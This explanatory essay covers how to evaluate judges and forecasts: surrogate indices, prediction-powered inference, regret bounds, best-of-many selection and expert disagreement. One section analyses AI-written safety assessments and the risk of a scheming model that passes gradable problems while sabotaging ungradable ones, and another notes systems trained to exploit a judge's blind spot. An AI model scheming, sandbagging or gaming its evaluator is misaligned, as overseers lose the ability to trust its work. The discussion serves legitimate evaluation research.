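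Seed questions also have to resemble the real ones. Questions about ordinary price changes may show which experts understand supermarkets, but not which ones understand a sudden change in trade rules. For an AI evaluator, the organiser also needs projects that finished after the model's training data ended.

### Early results in place of late ones

Known outcomes can calibrate early measurements too. The council may care how many residents will use the library regularly in five years, but a trial of the new layout gives it only six months of data. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) shows how to estimate long-term results by combining short-term data with older records. The council can use records from libraries that opened long ago to learn how later use relates to early measures, then use that relationship to predict five-year use from its trial data.

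Suppose the old records show that each extra weekly visit in the first six months goes with 0.3 extra regular users five years later, and each extra weekly loan with 0.5. If the new layout adds 20 visits and 4 loans a week, the predicted effect is $0.3 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 4 = 8$ extra regular users.

The key assumption is *surrogacy*, which means that once the council knows a library's early visits and loans, also knowing its layout would not help predict its later use. This fails if the layout affects later use in a way that the early measures miss, for instance if students tolerate the noise until their exams and then never return. The method also assumes *comparability*, which means that the relationship between early and late results is the same in the old libraries as in the trial. The council can't test either assumption with these data, because the trial has no late results and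 none of the old libraries had the new layout.

Athey and colleagues checked the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. They hid the long-term outcomes in Riverside and who had received training in three other places. Using six quarters of data, they then estimated an effect on employment close to the real nine-year effect. The standard error was 35% smaller than with the real outcomes, because the index leaves out later changes in employment unrelated to the training.

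One of their examples shows how the method can fail. People who click on an informative advert often want the product, so clicks predict purchases. A clickbait advert raises clicks without making anybody want the product, so clicks no longer predict purchases. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the website, reduces the error. Similarly, an AI judge's score may predict success well for plans that people wrote but badly for plans from a system trained to get high scores from that judge.

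Hidden common causes are another problem. People with more free time visit the library more often and are also more likely to remain members, so the records overstate how much an extra visit improves retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that in such cases a change can raise short-term engagement but lower long-term retention, which researchers call the *surrogate paradox*.

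Technology companies have the most experience of how often this happens. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that effects rarely change direction over time. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. But two months is still short, and the experiments tested changes to a service the company already understood well.

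The exceptions mostly involve quality, pricing or pushing users too hard for money. Facebook switched off some of its clickbait filters for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, even for choosing the early measures.

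### Correcting a judge with a small audit

Suppose 10,000 towns have each carried out a library plan, and an AI judge reads all the plans and passes 70% of them. Nobody can inspect 10,000 libraries, so auditors choose 200 plans at random and find out whether each plan succeeded. The judge had passed 72% of these 200 plans, but only 60% of the 200 succeeded.

The judge's 70% is evidently too high. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method that uses the audit to measure the judge's error and then corrects the full set. *PERRY* (2025), which builds on the method, describes its two parts: the average prediction over the large set, plus a correction from the small one. With $f$ for the judge's verdict (1 for a pass) and $Y$ for the real result (1 for a success), the estimate is

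$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i) = 0.70 + (0.60 - 0.72) = 0.58$$

The judge passed 72% of the audited plans and 70% of the full set, so the audited plans were probably slightly better than average by chance. The estimate is therefore 58% instead of the audit's 60%.

How much the judge's 10,000 verdicts add depends on how well they match the real results. Here are three judges that would all have passed 72% of the audited plans, of which 120 succeeded and 80 failed:

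| Audited plans the judge passed | Margin of error, original method | Margin of error, tuned method |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 successes and 24 failures | ±4.6 points | ±4.4 points |
| 108 successes and 36 failures | ±6.6 points | ±5.9 points |
| 86 successes and 58 failures | ±9.3 points | ±6.8 points |

The audit alone has a margin of ±6.8 points. Adding the first judge's verdicts narrows the margin as much as about 270 more audits would, while the second judge's verdicts barely help. The third judge does no better than chance and makes the original estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a number that is chosen from the data and shrinks towards zero when the judge is uninformative. For the second judge, the best multiplier is about a half, which moves the estimate to 59%.

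Anyone who treated the judge's verdicts as real outcomes would report 70%, with a margin of error under one point. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who plan a study this way overestimate its power and collect too few real results.

The method requires a random audit. If the auditors visit only libraries near the capital, they measure the judge's error only for those libraries. The method also requires outcomes that somebody can observe, so it can't estimate how rejected plans would have done. The corrected 58% describes all the plans together and doesn't show which of the judge's passes are mistakes, so a council choosing one plan learns little from it.

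### Predicting research results

Researchers can also use known outcomes to train a predictor. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models descriptions of two research ideas and asked which had worked better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs from older papers and let it search the earlier literature. It chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

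Untrained models got about half right, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That is a little harsh, because an answer counted as correct only if the model gave it again when the two ideas swapped places. Two separate guesses would both be correct only a quarter of the time. Training still made most of the difference.

Experts did no better than the untrained models. Groups of five researchers judged 45 pairs in their own areas, and the majority was right on 22 of them, or 48.9%. The trained system was right on 29, or 64.4%. With so few pairs, the system's advantage could be luck. The individual researchers sided with their majority 75.1% of the time, little more than the roughly 69% expected if all five had tossed coins.

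The system was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for the study of AI and human research proposals. This test was smaller, but the ideas' results could not have appeared in the training data.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to predict which of two research ideas would get better results. It chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. The test left out pairs with nearly equal results, which are the hardest to predict and often the ones on which a laboratory most needs advice.

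#### Learning from past experiments

A model can use known outcomes without training if it can read them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 records of AI experiments, which had used more than 171,000 hours on H100 chips. They asked Claude Opus 5, with and without records of earlier experiments, to predict how much a proposed change would improve an AI system.

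They measured success with the rank correlation between predicted and real improvements, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the results. They also measured *selection regret*. The model picked 3 changes out of 16 to test, and its regret was the difference between the best of the 16 and the best of its 3 picks.

| Records the model could read | Rank correlation without records | Rank correlation with records | Reduction in selection regret |
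|---|---|---|---|
| From the same research setting | 0.506 | 0.774 | 58.2% |
| From other settings only | 0.628 | 0.729 | 52.2% |

The two rows average over different sets of five settings, so their starting points differ. The benefit from other settings was uneven. Regret fell by 78% on experiments with a small Qwen3 model but rose slightly on a project called Marin.

Records mattered more than the choice of model or the amount of reasoning. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models ranked the changes slightly better when given records than the strongest did without them. Opus 5 reached a correlation of 0.89 at its lowest reasoning effort when given records, but no more than 0.65 at any effort without them.

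Past outcomes can also mislead. In most of the records, variants of Muon, a training method, improved results, so a simple statistical method that looked up similar past changes predicted a gain from one such variant on the Nanochat project. The variant made results worse because Nanochat already used Muon. Opus 5 predicted this loss almost exactly without any records. A council would make the statistical method's mistake if it read about successful library cafés and forgot that its own building already has one.

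### When a high correlation guarantees nothing

A better ranking doesn't always produce a better choice. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, the aim was to make a language model run faster. With records, Opus 5 ranked the proposed changes much better than the simple statistical method did, with a rank correlation of 0.88 against 0.62. But its three picks fell short of the best change by an average of 2.53 tokens a second, compared with 1.62 for the statistical method.

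In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) calculates the largest regret that any judge could cause while still having a given correlation with real outcomes. *Regret* here means the real result of the best option minus the real result of the option the judge picks.

An invented example shows why a high correlation can hide bad choices. A judge scores two library plans in three towns, and the table also gives each plan's real chance of success:

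| Town | Plan A, real | Plan B, real | Plan A, judge | Plan B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 90% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Average | 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Poor | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The judge picks the worse plan in every town and loses 10 points each time. Yet the correlation between its six scores and the six real values is 0.94. The correlation is high because the judge gives higher scores in richer towns, where any plan does better, but that doesn't help anybody choose between A and B.

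#### The condition on the number of candidates

In the worst case, all the squared error that a given correlation allows falls on the choices that matter. Suppose a judge picks one of $K$ candidates on each of $T$ tasks, and all outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Their variance is at most $1/4$, and a correlation of $r$ leaves a share $1-r^2$ of it unexplained. The total squared error can therefore be as large as $KT(1-r^2)/4$.

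To make the judge pick a candidate that is worse than the best by $g$, it is enough to move each of their two scores by $g/2$, so that they tie. This costs $2(g/2)^2 = g^2/2$ on each task. If the judge makes a mistake of this size everywhere, then

$$\frac{Tg^2}{2} \le \frac{KT(1-r^2)}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g \le \sqrt{\frac{K(1-r^2)}{2}}$$

With two candidates and a correlation of 0.94, the largest possible average loss is about 34 points. This maximum increases with more candidates, because a judge can achieve a high correlation by scoring options nobody would choose accurately, while still misjudging the best ones.

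Viola's full analysis shows that a correlation guarantees something only if

$$1 - r^2 < \frac{2.92}{K}$$

If the correlation is too low, a judge could pick a total failure on every task even when a perfect option was available. To rule this out, the correlation has to exceed about 0.71 with 5 candidates, 0.85 with 10, about 0.95 with 32, and about 0.99 with 113. A correlation of 0.9 no longer rules it out once there are 15 candidates.

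Published correlations rarely meet this condition when there are many candidates. Viola checked 798 correlations in four large collections of evaluators, such as reward models and automatic measures of translation quality, and 766 guaranteed nothing. Robotics papers compare fewer candidates, but none of the 51 correlations in eleven of those papers could guarantee a result within five points of the best. Even the highest correlation, 0.995, allowed a result 14.4 points below the best.

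#### What the worst case leaves out

These limits are worst cases. A judge whose mistakes are small and random will usually choose far better than its correlation guarantees. In Viola's simulations with the smallest random errors, the guaranteed limit was about 180 times the average regret. One automatic scorer for robots had a correlation of 0.992, which allowed a loss of up to 9.6 points, but it picked the best option on every task.

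A predictor that correlates well with real outcomes can still lead to bad choices. In one published comparison, a robot simulator's results had a correlation of 0.834 with real trials. Using the simulator to pick the best control program for each task lost 19.7 points on average, while using the best single program for every task would have lost 9.7.

A more useful statistic, which robotics researchers call the *mean maximum rank violation*, measures how much candidates really differ when the judge puts them in the wrong order. For each candidate on each task, find the largest real gap between it and any other candidate that the judge ranks wrongly against it. The statistic is the average of these gaps. In the library example every gap is 10 points, so the statistic is 0.10. When the judge has a clear favourite on every task, its regret is at most $K/2$ times the statistic. With two plans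 ($K = 2$), this limit is 10 points, which is exactly what the judge loses.

Even a perfect value doesn't show which single plan to use everywhere, because a judge can rank the plans correctly in each town and still exaggerate one plan's success in the town where it does best. Viola therefore recommends publishing the full tables of real outcomes and the judge's scores, so that readers can calculate the regret for their own decision.

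### Choosing the best-scored of many outputs

An AI system can write a thousand library plans overnight, and a council would want to read only the one its judge scores highest. This changes which of the judge's mistakes matter.

Suppose the plans' true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge scores every plan correctly except the one in a hundred that contains a persuasive but false forecast, which it scores three points too high. The judge's scores still have a 0.96 correlation with true quality, and their average is only 0.03 too high. A random audit of 200 plans would include about two with the false forecast.

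| Plans the judge chooses from | Chance that the winner has the false forecast | Average quality of the winner | Average quality of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 9% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 49% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 96% | 1.6 | 3.2 |

When the same judge chooses from a thousand plans instead of a hundred, the plan it chooses is no better, although much better plans are available. The larger search turns up rare plans that the judge overrates, and the judge nearly always chooses one of those.

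Training on the judge's scores will probably make the problem worse, because the system can learn to write the false forecast into every plan. The 1% measured before training is then no evidence about the plans it writes afterwards.

A council can protect itself by auditing the winning plans as well as a random sample. If the judge picks the best plan for each of 200 towns, the results in those towns show how far to trust its picks. Prediction-powered inference also works if the auditors sample from the winning plans. But someone still has to carry out the plans and observe the results, which is too dangerous for some decisions.

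### Safety assessments that cannot wait for the outcome

AI developers want to use AI systems for *alignment research*, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. One result of this research would be a safety assessment of the next, more capable model. In particular, it would estimate the chance that the model is *scheming*, or secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such assessments could be convincing and badly wrong, even if none of the AI systems doing the research is trying to sabotage it. Their argument has five main steps:

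1. Developers need an assessment that shows a low risk and gives accurate probabilities.
2. Producing it requires judgements that people get systematically wrong. Researchers have to decide what indirect tests reveal about a model's behaviour in the real world, and how to combine many related pieces of evidence.
3. Errors in AI-written research will probably be harder to find than errors in human research.
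4. In most fields, later experience corrects such errors. Here the first clear sign of one could be a catastrophe.
5. AI systems therefore have to make these judgements reliably the first time, and nobody yet has a proven way to train them to do so.

The second step includes a problem that no check of individual papers would reveal. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest the next model is safe. Suppose the risk of scheming starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall from 1 to 1 in 1,024, a risk of about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. The risk is then

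$$0.1 \times 50\% + 0.9 \times 0.1\% \approx 5.1\%$$

Even if every paper reports its own uncertainty carefully and honestly, the combined estimate can be fifty times too low. Researchers can list some of the assumptions the papers share, but others will be unknown. Papers can also depend on each other as a group even when no two of them are correlated, so a measure based on pairs, such as the effective number of judges, could miss this dependence.

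Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons for the third step. AI systems may make mistakes unlike those that human reviewers expect, produce too much work to review, or rely on arguments that people can't follow. Systems with the same training will also tend to make the same mistakes. The most persuasive reason is that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, much as the false forecast survived in the library plans. This supports the claim that the errors will be hard to see, but doesn't show that there will be many of them. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of research on this point.

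#### Training on tasks with known answers

One way to avoid relying on human approval is to train AI systems on tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, so that it will be good at designing new ones. Models that predict research results make this look possible, but their success doesn't show that a model can tell whether a test measures honesty. If the existing tests are poor, a model could predict their results perfectly and still design another poor test.

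Even if a judge picks perfectly on every task in a validation study, Viola's calculations suggest that the study needs 120 tasks to guarantee with 95% confidence that the judge will stay within five points of the best on new tasks. The study must also draw its tasks at random from the same population as the new ones. No number of easy tasks provides that guarantee for hard ones, and researchers can't draw at random from situations that would be dangerous to create.

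#### The hopeful case

Carlsmith's essay contains the best reply to Bowkis and colleagues, although it came out a year before their paper, which cites it. Carlsmith agrees that people judge research poorly when they can only think about it. But much alignment research consists of experiments, and people have a good record of judging experimental science. AI systems could start with the experimental research and use it to test ways of evaluating the rest.

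At first, the AI systems would also only have to match the best human researchers, not greatly surpass them. Evaluators could look at how a system produces its work as well as the work itself, just as readers who can't check a physics textbook can still ask who wrote and reviewed it.

Carlsmith suggests a way to test whether a skill carries over to problems people can't grade. If people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. The result gives some evidence about how a system trained on the first two levels would do on level 3. The level 2 problems work like seed questions. The method needs something like the comparability assumption behind the surrogate index, because the step from level 2 to level 3 has to resemble the step from level 1 to level 2.

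Carlsmith also expects companies to work hard on this problem, because they need to evaluate AI-written business strategies and cancer research. But he concedes that this may not be enough, because failed attempts in those fields are usually survivable, and solutions developed there may come too late for alignment research.

The disagreement is mainly about how much results at the lower levels can show. Carlsmith is right that they can show something, and a system that kept failing at level 2 would be a clear warning. But a safety assessment has to show that disaster is very unlikely. A few successful steps between levels can't show that, especially if the next model differs from earlier ones in the abilities that make it dangerous.

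Both sides would learn from the same experiments, which would replace some of the argument with measured success rates. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving AI systems research problems that people solved too recently for the answers to be in the training data. They also propose tasks that experts can grade but other people can't, to test whether a method of supervision helps non-experts reach the right verdict.

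Carlsmith accepts that the ladder doesn't work on a scheming system, which could do well on every problem that people can grade and sabotage the ones they can't. Developers would first have to rule out scheming in a model weak enough for people to examine, then use that model to help assess the next. Errors can accumulate along this chain. If each assessment has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that ten assessments are all correct is about 82%.

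## Telling evaluator error from legitimate disagreement

Known outcomes can show which judges make mistakes, but only on questions that have a correct answer. Suppose twelve residents read a council's plan for a library, and seven prefer the café while five prefer the quiet rooms. The five may have misread the plan, or they may understand it and care more about quiet. The votes look the same either way, so the council has to find out why the residents disagree.

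### Agreement and outcomes are separate matters

People tend to take lasting disagreement as a sign that a question is a matter of taste, and agreement as a sign that it has a factual answer. Neither inference is safe. Whether an outcome will settle a question and whether informed evaluators converge on an answer are independent, and all four combinations occur:

| | Informed evaluators converge | Informed evaluators stay divided |
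|---|---|---|
| An outcome will settle it | Will a flat roof without drains leak in its first winter? | How many people will use the library in 2060? |
| No outcome will settle it | Which coats look dated this season? | Should the ground floor hold a café or quiet rooms? |

Fashion leads people to agree even when no fact makes them right. In the early 1970s most people who followed fashion thought flared trousers looked smart, and by the mid-1980s most of them thought flares looked ridiculous, although nobody had learned anything new about the trousers.

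Long-range forecasts produce the opposite combination. The biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon disagreed for years about whether population growth would make raw materials scarcer, and argument did not bring them closer. In 1980 they bet on the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals. Ehrlich lost in 1990 because the prices had fallen. The result did not settle the larger dispute, since economists later calculated that Ehrlich would have won in more than half of the ten-year periods since 1900.

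The bottom row of the table needs care because some questions, such as how the rejected layout would have performed, have answers that nobody will ever observe. Before treating a question as one of values, the council should ask what fact would make an answer wrong. If someone can describe such a fact, the question is factual, even if nobody can check it.

### Finding the source of a split

The word "informed" also matters, because people who have read different pages of a plan will disagree for uninteresting reasons. Five steps remove these reasons one at a time:

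1. Repeat the judgement. A few weeks later, the evaluators judge the same plan again without seeing their earlier answers.
2. Share missing information. Everyone gets the same costs, drawings and forecasts.
3. Exchange reasons, in writing and before anybody meets.
4. Remove factual disputes. The council checks what it can. For the rest, it asks for conditional verdicts, such as "Suppose the upstairs rooms turn out to be quiet. Which layout would you choose then?"
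5. See what remains.

The residents have to judge the same thing twice before they get any new information. Otherwise, the council couldn't tell whether residents changed their answers because they had learned something or would have changed them anyway.

Suppose the council takes its twelve residents through the steps. When asked a second time, one supporter of the café and one supporter of quiet rooms switch sides. The vote is still seven to five for the café, but the council now knows that two of the twelve had no settled view. Two supporters of quiet rooms then learn that the budget includes soundproofing and change their minds, which makes the vote nine to three. While the residents exchange reasons, a café supporter realizes they misread the floor plan and switches sides, which makes it eight to four.

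The conditional question is the most informative. If the upstairs rooms were certain to be quiet, two more people would accept the café, making the vote ten to two in favor. If the rooms were certain to be noisy, three café supporters would oppose it, making the vote seven to five against. So five of the twelve disagree about noise, which an acoustic engineer can estimate. The other seven would give the same answer whatever the engineer found. Five of them want the café and two want quiet rooms, and legitimate disagreement is most likely among these seven.

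The council can also test whether people apply their stated standards consistently. A resident who says that quiet matters most should mark down any noisy design, including one by an architect they like. Passing all these tests shows only that nobody has found a mistake. All seven might share a false belief about how students work that none of them would think to question.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

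Repeated scores also allow a more exact analysis. *Noise*, the book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, separates bias from scatter and then divides the scatter further. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, apply the division to doctors who outline tumours for radiotherapy:

$$\text{system noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

*Level noise* is the difference between judges' averages, as when one doctor consistently draws larger outlines than another. *Pattern noise* is the difference in how judges respond to particular cases, such as one type of tumour. Part of it is *occasion noise*, which comes from passing causes such as tiredness. The rest is *stable pattern noise*, which arises when judges weigh the criteria in a case differently, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' review of the book *Noise*. The review also says that pattern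 noise is usually larger than level noise.

Here three invented judges score three library designs out of ten, twice each:

| Judge | Atrium | Courtyard | Tower | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisha | 9, 9 | 7, 9 | 4, 4 | 7 |
| Ben | 7, 5 | 7, 7 | 4, 6 | 6 |
| Chloe | 3, 3 | 5, 7 | 6, 6 | 5 |
| Design's average | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The differences between the designs' averages don't count as noise, because some designs may be better than others. The rest of the variation divides into three parts.

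Level noise measures how far the judges' averages are from the overall average of 6. The differences are 1, 0 and −1, so the squared level noise is $(1+0+1)/3 \approx 0.67$.

To calculate stable pattern noise, we first work out what each judge would give if the judges differed only in generosity. Aisha scores one point above average, so Aisha would give the Atrium 7 and the Tower 6, but actually gives them 9 and 4. Chloe scores one point below average and would give them 5 and 4, but actually gives them 3 and 6. All the other averages are as expected. Four of the nine combinations are off by two points, so the squared noise is $4 \times 2^2/9 \approx 1.78$.

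For occasion noise, compare each pair of scores. In four of the nine pairs the scores are two points apart, so each lies one point from the pair's average. The squared noise is $4/9 \approx 0.44$. Altogether,

$$\text{system noise}^2 \approx 0.67 + 1.78 + 0.44 = 2.89$$

and the system noise is about 1.7 points. Two scores per design give only a rough measure of a judge's inconsistency. The usual correction for this doubles the occasion part to 0.89 and lowers the level and stable pattern parts to about 0.57 and 1.58.

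The council can deal with level noise by subtracting each judge's average and reduce occasion noise by asking more often. Neither remedy affects the stable pattern, which is the largest part.

Published figures for pattern noise are not always comparable with this one. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) point out in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* that the formula they started from can give 0.49 when people agree perfectly about which statements are plausible. But their replacement measures how much the scatter varies from statement to statement, so it would be zero even if people split evenly on every one.

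#### What real panels look like

Level noise can be large even on factual questions. In *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026), two physicists graded 145 statements by an AI agent that runs laboratory measurements as correct, partly correct or wrong. They gave the same grade to 65% of them. Most of the disagreement came from one physicist being more lenient, and about 80% of the differences were a single step. Both physicists still gave higher scores to every session in which the agent could use the laboratory's full knowledge base than to those in which it couldn't. The difference in strictness did little harm because the purpose was to compare the two kinds of session.

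In grant reviews, strictness seems to matter much less. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders for *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026). Adjusting every score for the reviewer's general strictness would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications. Each reviewer read an application only once, so nobody can tell how much of this reflected stable differences in outlook and how much reflected day-to-day variation in a reviewer's judgment.

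Reviews by outside specialists disagreed about 15% more than other reviews, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted less disagreement. The specialists may have noticed debatable points that others missed, or they may have received the hardest applications. The data don't show which explanation is correct, or which disagreements were justified.

#### When a pattern is a standard

Aisha loves the Atrium, which has the café, and Chloe dislikes it. Perhaps Aisha thinks a library should bring people together and Chloe thinks it should let them concentrate. Perhaps Aisha used to work with the Atrium's architect. Or Chloe may have misread the noise forecast both times. All three explanations would produce the same scores, so no calculation on the scores can determine which is correct.

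Calling disagreement between evaluators "noise" assumes that it is unwanted. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, an interview with Nesterak, Kahneman defines noise as unwanted variability, mainly in organisations that need their judgments to be consistent. An insurance company, for example, doesn't want a customer's price to depend on which employee handles the file. When one such company tested its underwriters, their prices differed by about 55%, although its executives had expected 10%. Kahneman adds that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical.

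People sometimes disagree about whether variability is unwanted. American sentencing guidelines reduced the differences between judges until 2005, when the guidelines became advisory. Kahneman told Nesterak that the differences then returned to roughly their earlier level and that the judges were happier. The judges regarded their own sense of justice as part of the job, but a defendant who got three extra years because of it would probably consider that bad luck.

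The same choice arises when researchers look for unwanted influences on ratings. According to *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), no test can determine whether length is part of what a community values in writing or a by-product of how researchers collected the examples. Researchers have to decide what they mean by quality and should record the decision so that others can challenge it. Likewise, the council has to ask Aisha and Chloe for their reasons, check the factual ones and decide which of the others may count. It would probably reject friendship with the architect and accept a preference for quiet.

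### Experts who still disagreed

Three studies asked experts to judge material that had no simple answer key, then examined why the experts disagreed. All three studies conclude that much of the disagreement was legitimate. Their evidence partly supports this, but it also includes ambiguous questions, differences in strictness and disputes about facts.

#### Psychiatrists and chatbots

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together studying the rating scales and discussing practice cases. They then worked alone, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and correctness.

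The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 are commonly classed as poor. They disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts (average deviations of about 0.60 points) and least about replies to people with attention disorders (0.46).

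In interviews after the rating, the three experts described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and never try again. Expert C stressed culture and the limits of a chatbot's information about its user. C gave a high mark for "boundaries" only if the reply included a reminder that it came from an AI, not a professional. Very few did, so C gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2. On the same measure, Expert A was satisfied if a reply wasn't presented as therapy and suggested professional help.

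Jafari and colleagues conclude that further calibration could not resolve this disagreement, because one expert would have to abandon a clinical philosophy. That seems right about whether a chatbot should have to identify itself every time. But the rating scale combined that question with a simpler one, whether the chatbot did identify itself in the reply, which the psychiatrists could easily have agreed on. Rating the two questions separately would have shown exactly where the psychiatrists differed.

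The scores on boundaries also contain less case-by-case conflict than Jafari and colleagues suggest. They stress that C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all the replies, so the figure would be close to 92% whatever scores A had given. The disagreement is mostly level noise. There is a principled reason behind it, which the researchers could learn only from the interview, not from the scores.

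Other parts of the dispute are about facts, such as whether a cold reply makes people leave, which a trial could test. The experts may therefore disagree partly because nobody knows which replies help, as they might about any uncertain treatment. The paper is also inconsistent about the harm scores. It describes the scales as having 5 as the best score, but its analysis treats high scores as meaning more harm and concludes that C, who gave the highest, saw the most danger. If 5 was the best score, C saw the least danger, and the paper's description of C as consistently demanding is less convincing.

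The study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook and one rating of each reply, so it can't show how common these outlooks are or how stable the ratings are. It best supports the claim that trained people with the same instructions can apply different standards and explain them clearly.

#### Business proposals rated twice

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who scored AI-written business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. When the researchers asked for some of the scores again about three months later, 37.5% were the same, 37.5% had risen by one point and 25% had fallen by one point.

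These changes can't come from differences between people's values, because each expert was compared with themselves. An expert might have had a good reason to change a score, such as news about the market, but a panel that scored the proposals only once would have mistaken some of this variation for disagreement between experts. The paper doesn't give the number of scores, but all three percentages are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight.

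Lin and colleagues also tried to make a small Llama model imitate each expert by altering it with the expert's professional background and, in some versions, the expert's own account of how they scored. Adding that account made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts use knowledge they can't put into words, and that they may have made up tidy reasons afterwards. The small model may instead have made poor use of the extra text. If the experts' accounts really were unreliable, exchanging reasons would be a weaker way to diagnose disagreements than it seems, because people might defend reasons that had little to do with their scores.

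The model matched the experts' scores for technical validity 36% of the time and their scores for innovativeness only 4% of the time. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that innovativeness is more subjective. However, random guessing would match more than 4% of the time even on a twenty-point scale, so the model must have scored innovativeness consistently too high or too low, and the 4% is better evidence of that error than of subjectivity among the experts.

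#### Medical claims from Reddit

*Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to following the diagnostic steps. Five clinical experts judged health claims from Reddit, such as the idea that pineapple juice helps with sinus problems. They all saw the original post and the same ten summaries of clinical trials. They worked in three rounds and met during each one to discuss disagreements and improve the instructions. The meetings took four hours in total.

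In the final round, the five experts' overall verdicts still had a kappa of only 0.124, which makes their disagreement look worse than it was. The round covered five claims, and 20 of the 25 verdicts were "no relevant abstracts", which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. All five experts gave that verdict on three of the claims. The published counts imply that two experts chosen at random agreed at least 68% of the time.

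The discussions were more informative than the scores. Some disagreements came from unclear claims. One person had written that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", and the experts couldn't tell whether this meant easing menstrual symptoms or skipping periods, so they answered different questions. Asking the writer what the phrase meant could have fixed that.

Other disagreements remained after clarification. Suppose the experts agree that the claim "pineapple juice clears the sinuses within a few days" is false. One might call it a minor inaccuracy, because the juice may help a little over a longer time. Another might call it a serious falsehood, because somebody could delay proper treatment. Joseph and colleagues report that the experts often accepted each other's explanations as valid but still chose different labels. This is good evidence of legitimate disagreement, since each expert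 knew the other's reasons and found no mistake in them. However, the disagreement is about how serious the error is, and the experts could have given a single verdict on whether the claim was true.

### Whether discussion corrects errors

Discussion can bring scores closer together either because a good argument spreads or because people give way to a confident colleague. Jafari and colleagues kept their training session short partly for this reason. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that a grant panel's agreement after discussion may come from social influence, which reduces the spread of scores without adding information.

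The *Delphi method* aims to get the benefits of discussion without the pressure. Experts answer anonymously, a coordinator shows them a summary of everyone's answers and sometimes the reasons, and they answer again. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, who developed the method at the RAND Corporation, published an early trial in 1963. Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 in the first round and from 167 to 360 after five rounds. Nobody has ever been able to check the answer, so we can't tell from the narrower range whether the experts learned from each other or simply moved towards the middle.

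Forecasts can converge in the same way whether feedback makes their average more accurate or less. For example, five people forecast that library visits will rise by 3%, 4%, 5%, 12% and 16%, an average of 8%. After they see each other's numbers, the two highest forecasters lower theirs to 7% and 9%, which reduces the average to 5.6%. If visits rise by 4%, the feedback has reduced the average's error from 4 percentage points to 1.6. If visits rise by 16% because a new school opens next door, which only one forecaster knew about, the feedback has increased the error from 8 points to 10.4.

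Delphi therefore works if the people who know least move the most. On questions with known answers, this seems to happen more often than not. In Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of the experiments, Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in two. It did better than ordinary meetings in five of eight comparisons and worse in one. Many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weaker evidence about experts judging a building plan.

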